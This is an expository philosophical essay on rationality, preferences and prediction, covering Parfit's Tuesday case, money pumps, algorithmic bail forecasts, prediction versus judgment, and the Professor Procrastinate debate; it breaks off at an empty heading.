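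A utility function for someone who never minds Tuesday pain is easy to write. It subtracts one for each unit of pain on any other day and nothing for pain on a Tuesday. Ten units of pain on Tuesday have a utility of 0, and one unit on Wednesday has a utility of −1, so he chooses Tuesday. If he always maximises the expected value of this function, he meets all four conditions. The same is true of someone whose concern about pain varies with the phases of the moon. Bostrom later used Parfit's example in arguing that an agent with bizarre ends could still be intelligent.

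Parfit's own hedonist is less consistent, because his preferences change at midnight. Suppose on Monday he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. He pays £1 to have a much more painful one on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning, now terrified, he pays £100 to go back to the original booking. He has lost £101 and has the same operation booked as before. An instrumentalist can criticise him for this without criticising his ends, at least if he could have foreseen that he would switch back. But nobody could exploit Garfield in this way, because his attitude to Mondays never changes.

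Philosophers use a similar story, called a money pump, to defend transitivity. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose Maurice is planning to stay at home, and each of these preferences is worth more than £1 to him. A travel agent offers him a mountaineering trip for £1, and he accepts. He pays another £1 to switch to Rome, and another £1 to cancel Rome and stay at home, which leaves him with his original plan and £3 poorer. After a hundred rounds he would have lost £300.

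Maurice could protect himself by looking ahead. If he knows that the agent will make just these three offers, he can predict that if he accepts Rome, he will later swap it for staying at home, having paid £3 in total. He would rather go mountaineering for £1, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a pump that also works on people who look ahead, provided that the seller keeps coming back. One can still object that the pump shows only that Maurice's preferences could be expensive, and that he may never meet such a travel agent.

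A better argument against Maurice, which doesn't need a travel agent, is that if he could choose freely among all three holidays, his preferences wouldn't help him, because he would prefer another holiday to whichever one he chose. Parfit also thinks circular preferences are irrational, even if none of them is irrational on its own.

Other tests of consistency compare a series of choices with a single choice. According to *Rational choice*, any outcome someone could reach through a sequence of decisions should be among those she would have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes of that sequence. The abstract calls the resulting constraints on choices over ends "weak but non-vacuous". Garfield satisfies these constraints because he has a fixed ranking of pains and days, so he ends up with the same outcome whether he compares the options two at a time or all at once.

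### Maurice's defence

Maurice denies that he is inconsistent. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome than to the mountains. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, so in that case he would rather go. For Maurice, staying at home is therefore two different outcomes, depending on what he has turned down. From best to worst, he ranks them:

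1. staying at home when Rome was on offer
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when the mountains were on offer.

This ranking is not circular. The defence also seems fair, because people often care about what they turn down. In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a polite guest takes an apple from a full basket but leaves the last one for somebody else. It would be silly to accuse her of both preferring and not preferring an apple to nothing.

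Broome worries that anyone could use this defence. Suppose that Maurice's brother Leon has the same three preferences but isn't bored, frightened or ashamed. He too can distinguish staying at home instead of going to Rome from staying at home instead of going mountaineering, and he can distinguish the Rome and mountaineering outcomes in the same way. Each outcome then includes the option he turned down, so it can occur in only one choice between two options. But his preferences can be circular only if the same outcome occurs in more than one choice. If people may always distinguish outcomes like this, no set of choices between pairs of options can violate transitivity.

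A Humean could point out that transitivity would still constrain Leon's and Maurice's preferences. Given the rest of his ranking, Maurice must prefer staying at home when Rome was the alternative to staying at home when the mountains were the alternative. But nobody can offer him a choice between these two outcomes, because each depends on a different alternative. Broome calls such preferences non-practical, and doubts that a Humean can explain what makes it true that someone has them.

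To give transitivity some force, we need a rule about when two outcomes count as different. Broome proposes that they are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's concern about cowardice may pass this test, but Leon's distinctions do not. But the rule assumes that it is irrational to care about some differences, which is a claim about ends. Broome argues that "moderate" Humeans, his term for those who accept any consistent preferences, must either allow circular preferences or accept that reason restricts what people may care about.

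Broome's rule would also make Garfield inconsistent if it is not rational to care about the day of the week. Garfield prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Monday, but he prefers mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Thursday. If the days do not count, he prefers agony to mild pain and also mild pain to agony. Whether he is consistent therefore depends on whether "mild pain on Monday" and "mild pain on Wednesday" are different outcomes, so we cannot always judge someone's consistency without deciding what is worth caring about.

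### The instrumentalist's answer

Instrumentalists can reply that which outcomes count as different depends on what the agent cares about, whether or not it is rational to care about it. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends moderate Humeanism along these lines. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision already includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can distinguish two ways of staying at home because he cares about being a coward, while Leon cannot because the distinction doesn't matter to him.

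This answer works only if we can tell what Maurice cares about apart from the choices he is trying to excuse. Otherwise the mere fact that Leon's preferences are circular would let us say that he cares about what he turned down. But there is usually other evidence. If Maurice is telling the truth, he will probably feel ashamed when he stays at home after refusing the mountains, and he may be relieved if a storm closes the passes before he has to decide.

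The travel agent's offers would also help to show whether Maurice means it. Once the agent has offered him the mountains, staying at home would be cowardly, even if he has held a ticket to Rome since then. If he really cared about not being cowardly, he would pay £1 for the mountains and another £1 for Rome, then refuse to pay to go home. If he paid the third £1, he would be choosing what he had described as the worst outcome, and we would have good reason to think he had made up his excuse.

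Consistency can then restrict what people prefer without any judgment about what is worth caring about. The instrumentalist must give up the idea, popular with some economists, that preferences are only patterns of choice. This is a minor concession for philosophers who already think of desires as states of mind that also affect what people feel and notice. A more awkward problem is that someone might sincerely care, for its own sake, about every difference in what he had turned down. He could keep switching among the same trips for the rest of his life, paying the travel agent each time, and the instrumentalist could not call him inconsistent.

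The instrumentalist has to say the same about Garfield, who does care which day it is. His preferences are consistent because the day matters to him, and the travel agent could not make money from him. To show that he is irrational, we would have to argue, as Parfit does, that the greater pain gives him a reason to avoid it whether or not he cares about it.

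## Bail decisions: what a forecast leaves undecided

Parfit's hedonist can predict exactly how much each operation will hurt, and the dispute is about what he should want. In bail decisions, the goal seems settled and the prediction is uncertain. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law requires the judge to base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, and guilt and punishment are decided later. If a forecast alone can ever settle what to do, it should be able to in this case.

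### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's forecasts. The data, described in their 2017 working paper, cover 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges after arrests between 2008 and 2013. New York, unusually, told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted that. In the study, "crime" in New York usually means failing to appear.

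The researchers trained the algorithm on defendants whom judges had released. The data included each defendant's current charge, criminal record, age, and whether he later missed a court date, but not his race. The algorithm built a series of small decision trees, which sort defendants by yes-or-no questions such as whether they have missed court before. Each new tree corrects errors in the earlier ones, and together they give a probability that the defendant will fail to appear. The researchers then tested these probabilities on cases they had kept out of the training data.

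Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. The judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have known about it and thought that jailing people was worse. The second explanation would be a difference about ends, not a prediction error.

To tell these explanations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. If they differed only in how much risk they would accept, a stricter judge should have jailed the same people as a lenient one, plus the riskiest of the rest. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all their additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. This suggests that judges ranked defendants badly,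 at least if they cared only about court appearances. A judge who also wanted to keep parents with their children might have released a riskier defendant on purpose, and the data did not include family circumstances.

The comparison is also difficult because nobody knows whether the people in jail would have come to court. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the data do not mention tattoos. The algorithm would learn about young defendants only from those without tattoos, and would underestimate the risk of releasing those with them. The researchers call this the selective labels problem. To simulate releasing someone a judge jailed, they assumed he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They did not need this assumption to simulate jailing someone a judge released, because they knew what he did.

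### Two policies from one forecast

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated ranking all defendants by predicted risk and jailing the riskiest first. They estimated that the city could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as before, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with the same crime rate as before. In the working paper, judges jailed 26.4% of defendants, and 11.3% of all defendants were released and then missed court. Applying the estimated reductions to these rates gives roughly the following numbers for every 1,000 defendants.

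| | Jailed | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, same jailing rate | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, same crime rate | 153 | 113 |

The gains depend partly on what the researchers assumed jailed people would have done if released. When they assumed instead that everyone whom the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court, the reduction in crime was still 58% as large and the reduction in jailing 44% as large.

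Both policies are better than the judges' decisions for anyone who wants less crime and less jailing, but a city cannot adopt both. The first jails 111 more people than the second, and 28 of them would otherwise have missed court. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether preventing one missed appearance is worth jailing about four people, when the average stay in a New York jail was about two months. No one can decide this from the algorithm's accuracy, because both policies use the same ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues reported these two policies because they did not know how judges or society would weigh crime against jail. The city could also choose any policy in between.

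With a perfect forecast, the city could jail only the people who were going to miss court, without jailing three others for each of them. But it would still have to decide whether a missed court date is bad enough to justify locking someone up for two months.

The city would also have to choose what to predict. The algorithm that predicted failures to appear would have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3% at the same jailing rate. When the researchers trained it to predict those arrests instead, the reduction was 57.3%. They also found that limiting how many black and Hispanic defendants the algorithm jailed would lose little of the reduction in crime. A city that wanted such a limit would have to decide whether each group's share of those jailed should match its share of all defendants or its share of those the judges jailed.

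Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges a narrow aim. They warn against drawing similar conclusions about sentencing. Judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse when they sentence, so an algorithm could predict reoffending better than any judge and still recommend worse sentences.

### What happened when judges had risk tools

The New York data are now more than a decade old, and the simulations assumed that judges would follow every recommendation. Later research supports the claim that judges make avoidable mistakes. In a study of New York bail decisions, described in the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 32% of judges decided in ways inconsistent with maximising expected utility. He estimated that an algorithm would be 20% more accurate about who returns to court,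 but stressed that whether using one would be better depends on the goals of the justice system. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) calls algorithms in criminal justice and several other fields a "free lunch", but recommends more development and testing rather than immediate expansion.

Judges do not always use risk tools as the designers expect. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges changed their sentences when they first received risk scores but relied on the scores less over time. They also considered factors other than the risk of reoffending, such as the defendant's age. Youth can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, but it can also seem a reason for mercy, so a judge might accept the forecast and still give a shorter sentence.

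Many tools do more than predict. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers chose at random which cases came with a report from the tool. The tool uses nine facts about a defendant to calculate separate scores for failing to appear, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It then combines the scores with other factors to recommend what the judge should do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which studies the same tool, found that its recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions where the two differed. The tool's designers also had to choose how much risk should lead to cash bail, so this difference does not show that the judges expected less misconduct.

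A change in Kentucky in June 2011 made it possible to separate the effect of recommendations from that of forecasts. Before then, judges received a prediction of each defendant's risk but no advice. Afterwards, they also received a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 50%, although the predictions had not changed. She thinks this was probably because judges had less to fear from a bad outcome, since they could share the blame with the legislature that had made the recommendation. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges with more black defendants were less likely to follow the advice.

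Albright's result weakens one of the arguments in the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which judges changed their decisions after receiving guidelines based on predicted risk. They take this as a sign that the judges had been predicting badly, because judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. But the guidelines may also have protected the judges from blame, as the recommendations seem to have done in Kentucky. A judge who wanted to avoid blame could have followed them without learning anything about the defendants.

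Some researchers now include the value of outcomes in their evaluations. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah to assess the Public Safety Assessment by the expected utility of the decisions it leads to.

### How payoffs set the threshold

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a choice between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action pays S whatever happens. The risky one pays R if the state of the world is good and r if it is bad, where R > S > r. If the probability of the good state is p, the risky action has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)r. This is more than S when

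p > (S − r)/(R − r).

Suppose that R is 10, S is 4 and r is −10. The threshold is then 14/20, or 0.7, so the risky action is right if the good state is more than 70% likely. If the bad outcome is much worse, with r at −40, the threshold rises to 44/50, or 0.88. If the forecast is 0.8, the risky action is therefore right in the first case and the safe one in the second.

Releasing a defendant is a risky action in this sense, and the good state is that he comes to court. In the New York simulation, 28 of the 111 people whom only the first policy jails would have missed court, so about 75% would have appeared. An official who values an appearance at 10, jailing at 4 and a missed trial at −10 would release a defendant with that chance of appearing. If she valued a missed trial at −40, she would jail him. Both valuations are compatible with the same forecast, but the first supports jailing fewer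 people and the second supports reducing crime.

Treating jail as the safe action is a simplification, because it is surely worse to jail someone who would have come to court than someone who would not. Suppose the official assigns a value of 0 to jailing a defendant who would have come, 4 to jailing one who would not, and −10 to a missed trial. She should then release anyone whose chance of appearing is above about 0.58, compared with 0.7 before. The threshold changes because she takes a different view of how bad it is to jail people unnecessarily, and she needs no further information about defendants to change it.

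Economists usually assume that people already know their payoffs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, drop this assumption and use "judgment" for the effort of finding them out. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank would approve a payment it knew was honest and refuse one it knew was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also has to work out how bad it would be to offend an honest customer or to pay a thief.

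The bank needs less judgment when it is certain, because it only has to know which outcome is better, not by how much. Even so, better prediction does not always make judgment less valuable.

### When better prediction makes judgment more valuable

Suppose a café owner is considering renting a second site. Keeping just the one café would be worth 4 to her. The new site would be worth 10 if a tram line opens on time and −10 if it is late, and the two are equally likely. She hasn't yet thought much about what running two cafés would be like. If she did, she might realise that she would love it, which would raise the value of success to 20, or that she would hate the hours, which would lower it to 0. Agrawal and colleagues call these two discoveries, which are equally likely, a hidden opportunity and a hidden cost.

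Without a forecast, the new site has an expected payoff of 0, so she stays as she is. Learning that she would hate the hours would not change her decision. But if she learned that she would love the work, the expected payoff would rise to 5 and she would rent the site, gaining 1 compared with staying.

Now suppose she can find out for certain whether the tram will be on time. If it will be late, she stays, whatever she thinks of the work. If it will be on time, she plans to rent, and learning that she would love the work makes no difference. But learning that she would hate it lets her avoid a site worth 0 and take an option worth 4 instead. Since the tram is on time half the time, this discovery is now worth 2 on average. With the forecast, looking for hidden costs is more valuable and looking for hidden opportunities is less valuable.

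If she is equally good at discovering both, better prediction makes her judgment more valuable overall when

S − r > 2(R − S).

In other words, she must stand to lose more than twice as much by taking the risk as she could gain. Here she could lose 14 and gain 6, so the condition holds. If a late tram were less bad for her, with r at −6, she could lose only 10 and the condition would fail. Without a forecast, discovering that she would love the work would then be worth 3. With a perfect forecast, discovering that she would hate it would still be worth only 2, so the forecast would make judgment less valuable.

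The answer varies for another reason in the 2019 model, where judgment takes time and the owner has to think separately about what the site would be worth with a tram and without one. With a forecast, she knows which of the two to think about. Agrawal and colleagues show that if thinking is slow but still worth doing, better prediction makes an improvement in her judgment more valuable. If she thinks quickly, the improvement helps her more without a forecast, because she would then consider both possibilities and use it twice. If thinking is so slow that she would not bother even if she knew about the tram, a small improvement in her judgment is worth nothing with or without a forecast.

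### Predicting people's judgments

A machine might also learn to predict judgments. The 2019 chapter says that finding payoffs "is not a prediction problem" because machines had no good way to work out what people value, but that could change. In their other paper, Agrawal and colleagues accept that each time a person overrides a machine because of a hidden drawback, the machine gets an example to learn from. After enough examples, it might predict when the person would object. They note that some situations are too rare to learn from, that people may keep information private, and that workers may sabotage the training if they expect the machine to replace them. None of these obstacles shows that judgment is impossible to predict.

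Kleinberg and colleagues had already tried something similar by training a second algorithm to predict whether judges would release a defendant, without giving it data on who later missed court. They then simulated jailing people in order, starting with those this "predicted judge" was most likely to jail. The second most lenient fifth of judges had reduced crime by 9.9% compared with the most lenient fifth. Jailing the same number of people in the predicted judge's order would have reduced it by 13.4%, and jailing them in order of predicted risk would have reduced it by 20.1%. Kleinberg and colleagues think the predicted judge did better than the real ones because it left out influences such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, which had made decisions less consistent without making them more accurate.

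A prediction of people's judgments can therefore be a better guide than the judgments themselves. But to learn that the predicted judge did better, the researchers had to compare its decisions with records of who came to court. They used that measure because the law had made coming to court the aim. If every judge in the city had been too harsh on people with drug charges, the predicted judge would have been too harsh on them as well.

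Learning from choices also mixes up what people believe with what they value. Suppose two judges release the same man, who has an 80% chance of coming to court. One judge estimates his chance correctly and requires at least 70% for release. The other requires at least 88% but wrongly thinks his chance is 90%. A machine could predict both decisions perfectly without showing that the second judge would have jailed him if she had known his actual chance. To advise her, the machine would have to predict what she would choose if she were better informed.

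Even a perfect prediction of this kind is about what someone would choose. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that 80% of well-informed judges would jail a certain defendant. To conclude that he ought to go to jail, we need a further premise, such as that a judge should do what most well-informed judges would do. People could defend this premise by citing judges' experience or the value of treating similar cases alike. They could also reject it on the grounds that the views of victims or defendants should count too. The machine could predict how many people would accept the premise, but we could still ask whether they were right to.

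An instrumentalist might answer that a correct forecast is enough when one person is choosing for herself. Suppose a machine predicts that the café owner, if she knew the facts and thought carefully, would hate running two cafés and prefer to keep one. On a desire-based theory of the kind Williams defended, her reasons depend on what sound deliberation would lead her to want, so she could learn from a correct forecast what she has reason to do. The instrumentalist still relies on a premise connecting what people want with what they ought to do, but that premise is instrumentalism itself, and someone who accepts it does not need a separate judgment about whether a second café is worth having.

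Parfit would disagree. He could accept a forecast that the man at the button would still want a nuclear war after careful reflection, but deny that this gave the man any reason to start one.

The instrumentalist's answer is also harder to apply than it seems. The machine would learn from choices that the café owner made when she was tired, rushed or misinformed, and nobody has a record of what she would have chosen after ideal reflection. Its designers would have to decide which of her past choices to treat as mistakes. An instrumentalist can tell them to correct for false beliefs and badly chosen means. But as Korsgaard argued against Williams, it is a further question which principles belong to sound deliberation. Two machines built on different principles might give the owner different advice.

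Unlike the café owner's decision, a bail decision involves several people's ends. The defendant wants to go home, a victim may want him in jail, and the judge may want to avoid blame. Even if a machine predicted all these preferences correctly, its predictions would not determine whose wishes the court should serve. New York's legislators had settled part of this by telling judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court, but had left open how many people it was worth jailing to prevent one missed appearance.

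## Professor Procrastinate: predicting one's own choice and making it

People who receive a forecast about their own choice can make it true or false by how they choose. By contrast, a judge can jail a defendant who is likely to miss his trial, but she cannot decide for him to come to court. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) discuss an example of the first kind in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He would do it better than anyone else, and nothing would stop him. But if he accepts, he will probably keep putting the review off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find a less suitable reviewer who will get it done.

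Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If there is a 10% chance that he would write it, accepting has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so he should decline. He should accept only if the chance is above 50%.

The professor's ends are ordinary. He wants the book to get a good review, and he knows his own habits. Philosophers who accept all these facts still disagree about what he ought to do.

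### Declining or accepting

To keep the case simple, actualists and possibilists usually suppose that he could write the review but definitely would not. They disagree about whether he may treat his future laziness as a fact to plan around. Actualists, such as Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because what a person ought to do now depends partly on what he would do later. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because he can both accept and write the review, and doing both would be best.

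If the professor accepts, as possibilists recommend, he will bring about the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) points out that the possibilists' verdict stays the same however bad that outcome is. In their view, he ought to accept even if the lack of a review would ruin the author's career.

Possibilists can reply that Procrastinate also has a conditional obligation. He ought to accept and write, but if he is not going to write, he ought to decline. This is sensible guidance, but if he knows he is not going to write, it is the same as the actualists' guidance. The two sides then disagree only about whether he has done anything wrong by declining.

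A friend who knew the professor's habits would presumably tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers that good advice can be false. Suppose hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what he is told. We should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. This may explain why the friend should tell the professor to decline, but it does not help the professor, who has to advise himself.

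Possibilism also seems wrong about some purely self-interested choices. Christopher Woodard imagines a woman who is afraid of flying. The best thing for her would be to buy a plane ticket and use it, but if she bought one, she would not board the plane. It seems foolish for her to buy the ticket just because she could board.

Actualism, on the other hand, seems to excuse people too easily. A reliable colleague with a 90% chance of writing the review ought to accept, since accepting has an expected value of 8, but the professor escapes the work by being unreliable.

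It also seems to give him obligations he cannot fulfil together. By the actualists' test he ought to accept and write, because that would be better than anything else he could do over the next few months, but he also ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter has argued that a person should be able to do everything he ought to do, and Jackson and Pargetter themselves say that no ethical theory should make this impossible.

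In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply that actualism does not make it impossible. Suppose the professor accepts and writes the review. It is then false that he would not write it if he accepted, so it is also false that he ought to decline, and he has done everything he ought. He can therefore avoid failing in any obligation, but he would do so by removing one obligation rather than fulfilling it. As things stand he has both obligations, and if Kiesewetter's principle is about the obligations a person actually has, actualism still violates it.

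Jackson and Pargetter add that we judge whether he ought to accept by comparing accepting with what he would do instead, but judge what he ought to do over the whole period by comparing complete courses of action. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* agrees, and argues that possibilists misjudge his particular decision about whether to say yes. The distinction explains how both verdicts could be true, although the professor can send the editor only one answer.

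Holly Smith, who published the original version of the case in 1978, avoids the conflict by narrowing what counts as an option. On her account, a person is able today to do something later only if he would do it if he wanted to today. If the professor's enthusiasm would fade before he started writing, writing the review is not among his options today, and his only obligation is to decline. This satisfies Kiesewetter's principle, but it excuses the professor even more, because he no longer ought to accept and write.

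### Probabilities for one's own choices

The editor can use the 10% figure as she would use a weather forecast. Some philosophers think the professor cannot use it that way if writing the review is part of what he is deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone deliberating about an act should not assign a probability to it, a thesis with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

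The thesis does not apply to later choices that a person is not yet deliberating about. If the professor is deciding only whether to accept, he can treat the writing as a future event and give it a probability of 10%. But if he is deciding between declining and a plan to accept and write, the thesis rules out the 10% figure. The expected value of −8 therefore assumes that he has already separated accepting from writing, as actualists do.

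Spohn's main argument, from 1977, is that the probabilities an agent assigns to his own acts are irrelevant to his choice between them. To decide whether to cover his field, the farmer needed to know how likely rain was, but not how likely he was to cover it.

Spohn also argues from betting. Suppose one ticket costs £1 and pays £11 if it rains, and another costs £90 and pays £100 if it rains. Both make a £10 profit if it rains, but the cheap ticket is worth buying if the probability of rain is above about 9%, and the expensive one only if it is above 90%. Now suppose the tickets pay out if the buyer orders red wine. He can buy either ticket, order red and make £10, so he has no reason to prefer the cheap one. His willingness to bet depends on the profit, not the odds, so it does not reveal any probability.

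Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to argue that if the professor assigned probabilities to his own choices, he would have nothing left to decide. Suppose he prefers declining, and a colleague offers him a ticket that pays £10 if he declines. He can buy it and then decline, so he should be willing to pay any price up to £10. If his probabilities match the bets he would accept, he must already be certain that he will decline. Levi thinks a person can deliberate only among acts he regards as serious possibilities, so accepting is no longer an option for the professor. Only declining is left, and the rule that he should choose the best option excludes nothing.

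Levi says that people's probabilities for their own options are useless in deliberation, because people cannot use them to calculate expected values. He does not say that having such probabilities is incoherent. He also assumes that the agent will do whatever he chooses. This is reasonable for declining an invitation but not for writing a review, since the professor could choose today to write it and still not have written it by June.

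### Hájek's replies

Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Someone choosing a wine is uncertain what she will choose, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. She can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a glass of petrol. The thesis would also restrict beliefs about things other than one's own choices. Suppose a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to choosing Iraq, he may not assign one to his wife's worrying either.

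Some arguments for the thesis appeal to agency. Huw Price has claimed that, from the chooser's point of view, there is no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else. She knows what she ordered on other evenings, and she can notice a slight inclination towards the red that nobody else can detect. Jennie Louise considers a related argument, that predicting one's own act means seeing oneself as an object pushed around by outside causes. But a friend can predict what someone will order without denying that she is free to order something else, and Hájek sees no reason why the person ordering could not do the same.

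Hájek responds to Levi's argument that there would be nothing left to decide by pointing out that rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even someone who was certain might have to deliberate to find out which choice was rational. And a person who is certain that she will not order the white wine is still able to order it.

Hájek answers both betting arguments by denying that probabilities are the same as betting rates. He is confident every night that he will fall asleep. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because worrying about the money would keep him awake. A bet on one's own choice can likewise affect the choice. This is a good reply, but it does not answer Levi's complaint that the probabilities are useless.

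Hájek argues that some decision theories need probabilities for a person's own acts. Jeffrey's theory uses the probability of each state given an act, which he defines as the probability of the state and the act together, divided by the probability of the act. But Hájek would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic, which would remove the need for this division. Brian Skyrms's model is a better example. In it, a person begins undecided, with some probability for each option. She uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities, raises the probability of the options that do better than her present state of indecision, and repeats the process until one option is almost certain. The model is useful in games, where the best move can depend on what other players expect her to do.

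### What the two sides can agree on

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of the dispute is about words, but that the thesis has a core worth defending. Hájek objects that a person's probabilities for her options would have to vanish when she started deliberating and reappear when she finished. Liu and Price reply that something similar happens whenever people take time to revise their beliefs. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now thinking about new evidence. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. We can still call the old figure her probability, but she is no longer relying on it.

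They trace the core of the thesis to what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. When someone asks herself whether she believes that it is raining, she normally considers the weather, not her own psychology. Similarly, when someone who is deciding asks herself what she will do, she considers what there is reason to do. In their example, a guest at a bed and breakfast keeps predicting that he will order toast the next day and then not ordering it. Eventually the owner asks him whether he will have toast today, and also whether he expects to order it. Once he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

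On this account, people can know what they are about to do by deciding to do it, but they cannot settle the question from evidence about themselves while they are still deciding. A phone in the guest's pocket might correctly predict what he will order, but it is not responsible for the choice.

This fits a point that Levi's critics accept. The philosopher James Joyce thinks that people can have probabilities for their own options, but he also says that it is always a fallacy to conclude that one should do something because one is likely to do it. The professor would commit this fallacy if he treated the fact that he is unlikely to write the review as a reason not to write it. He can treat it as a reason not to accept without committing the fallacy, because accepting and writing are different acts, and he can predict the later one while choosing whether to do the earlier one.

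### Things that are hard to do

Unlike toast, the review needs effort over several weeks, and the professor has to commit himself to it now. In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply published with Hájek's paper, Vavova argues that ordering wine is too easy an example to show the problem. She borrows a harder one from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, but has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. If she believes she will probably give up training, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. If she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

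Vavova compares her with someone who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first woman would be wrong to think about her training the way the second thinks about the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. Treating her training as a matter of luck might also cause her to fail.

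Vavova thinks the first woman should still consider her record, because a smoker who forgets how hard it is to stop may try to do so alone, in a stressful month, and fail. Deliberation therefore "complicates" prediction without eliminating it. Vavova suggests that the woman might be more confident of success than the statistics imply, or might regard the statistics as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, but admits that this is only a sketch.

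The suggestion that people can justifiably be more confident than their records imply is doubtful. The professor cannot raise his estimate from 10% to 60% just because writing the review is up to him, since the reviews he failed to write in the past were also up to him. Something has to be different this time. He could ask the editor to call him every Friday, or promise a colleague a draft by the end of the month. If this raised his chance of writing the review to 60%, accepting would have an expected value of 2, and he should accept unless the trouble of the arrangements outweighs that.

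### White on intentions and means

Accepting is a necessary means to writing the review, and the professor has good reason to want the review written. It doesn't follow that he has a reason to accept, and White explains why in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*. He imagines that he can spend the afternoon either with his friend Gilly, who lives to the north across a river, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Seeing Gilly would be worthwhile, and he must cross the river to do it. But if he is going to the exhibition, crossing the river would be pointless, and it is odd to say that he has a reason to cross.

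Niko Kolodny and John Brunero explain this by prediction. They hold that a person's reason to take a step depends partly on how likely the step is to lead to the end, and that the person's intentions are evidence of that likelihood. If White intends to see the exhibition, he is unlikely to end up at Gilly's house, so he has little reason to cross the river.

White objects that this lets people strengthen their reasons just by making a choice. Suppose seeing Gilly is worth 10 and the exhibition 6, and he is 90% likely to reach whichever he intends and 10% likely to reach the other. If we measure a reason's strength by multiplying value by probability, intending to see the exhibition gives him a reason of strength 5.4 to walk south and 1 to walk north. Choosing the worse afternoon has given him more reason to walk towards it. White regards this as a milder form of bootstrapping, the problem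 that arose when Jo's decision to commit a murder seemed to give her a reason to use a cleaver.

White's solution is that the value of seeing Gilly gives the agent a reason to walk north in order to see her, rather than a reason simply to walk north. He has this reason whatever he intends, but he acts on it only if he walks north to see her. White gives the example of someone who skips an important protest. Needing to visit his mother in hospital could justify skipping it in order to visit her, but not skipping it in order to watch television.

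This means that the professor has a reason to accept in order to write the review. If he accepts only to please the editor, the value of a good review does not justify accepting. But White's principle does not by itself imply that he should decline. He might accept intending to write the review, and so do what he had a reason to do, yet never write it. To decide whether this reason is strong enough to justify accepting, he has to consider how likely he is to follow through.

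White's objection does not prevent the professor from relying on his forecast. White accepts that intentions are evidence about what people will do, but he objects to people treating their intention to pursue an end as grounds for thinking they have enough reason to take the means to it. The professor's forecast is based on his past failures to write reviews, which he cannot change by deciding something today.

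### A perfect forecast

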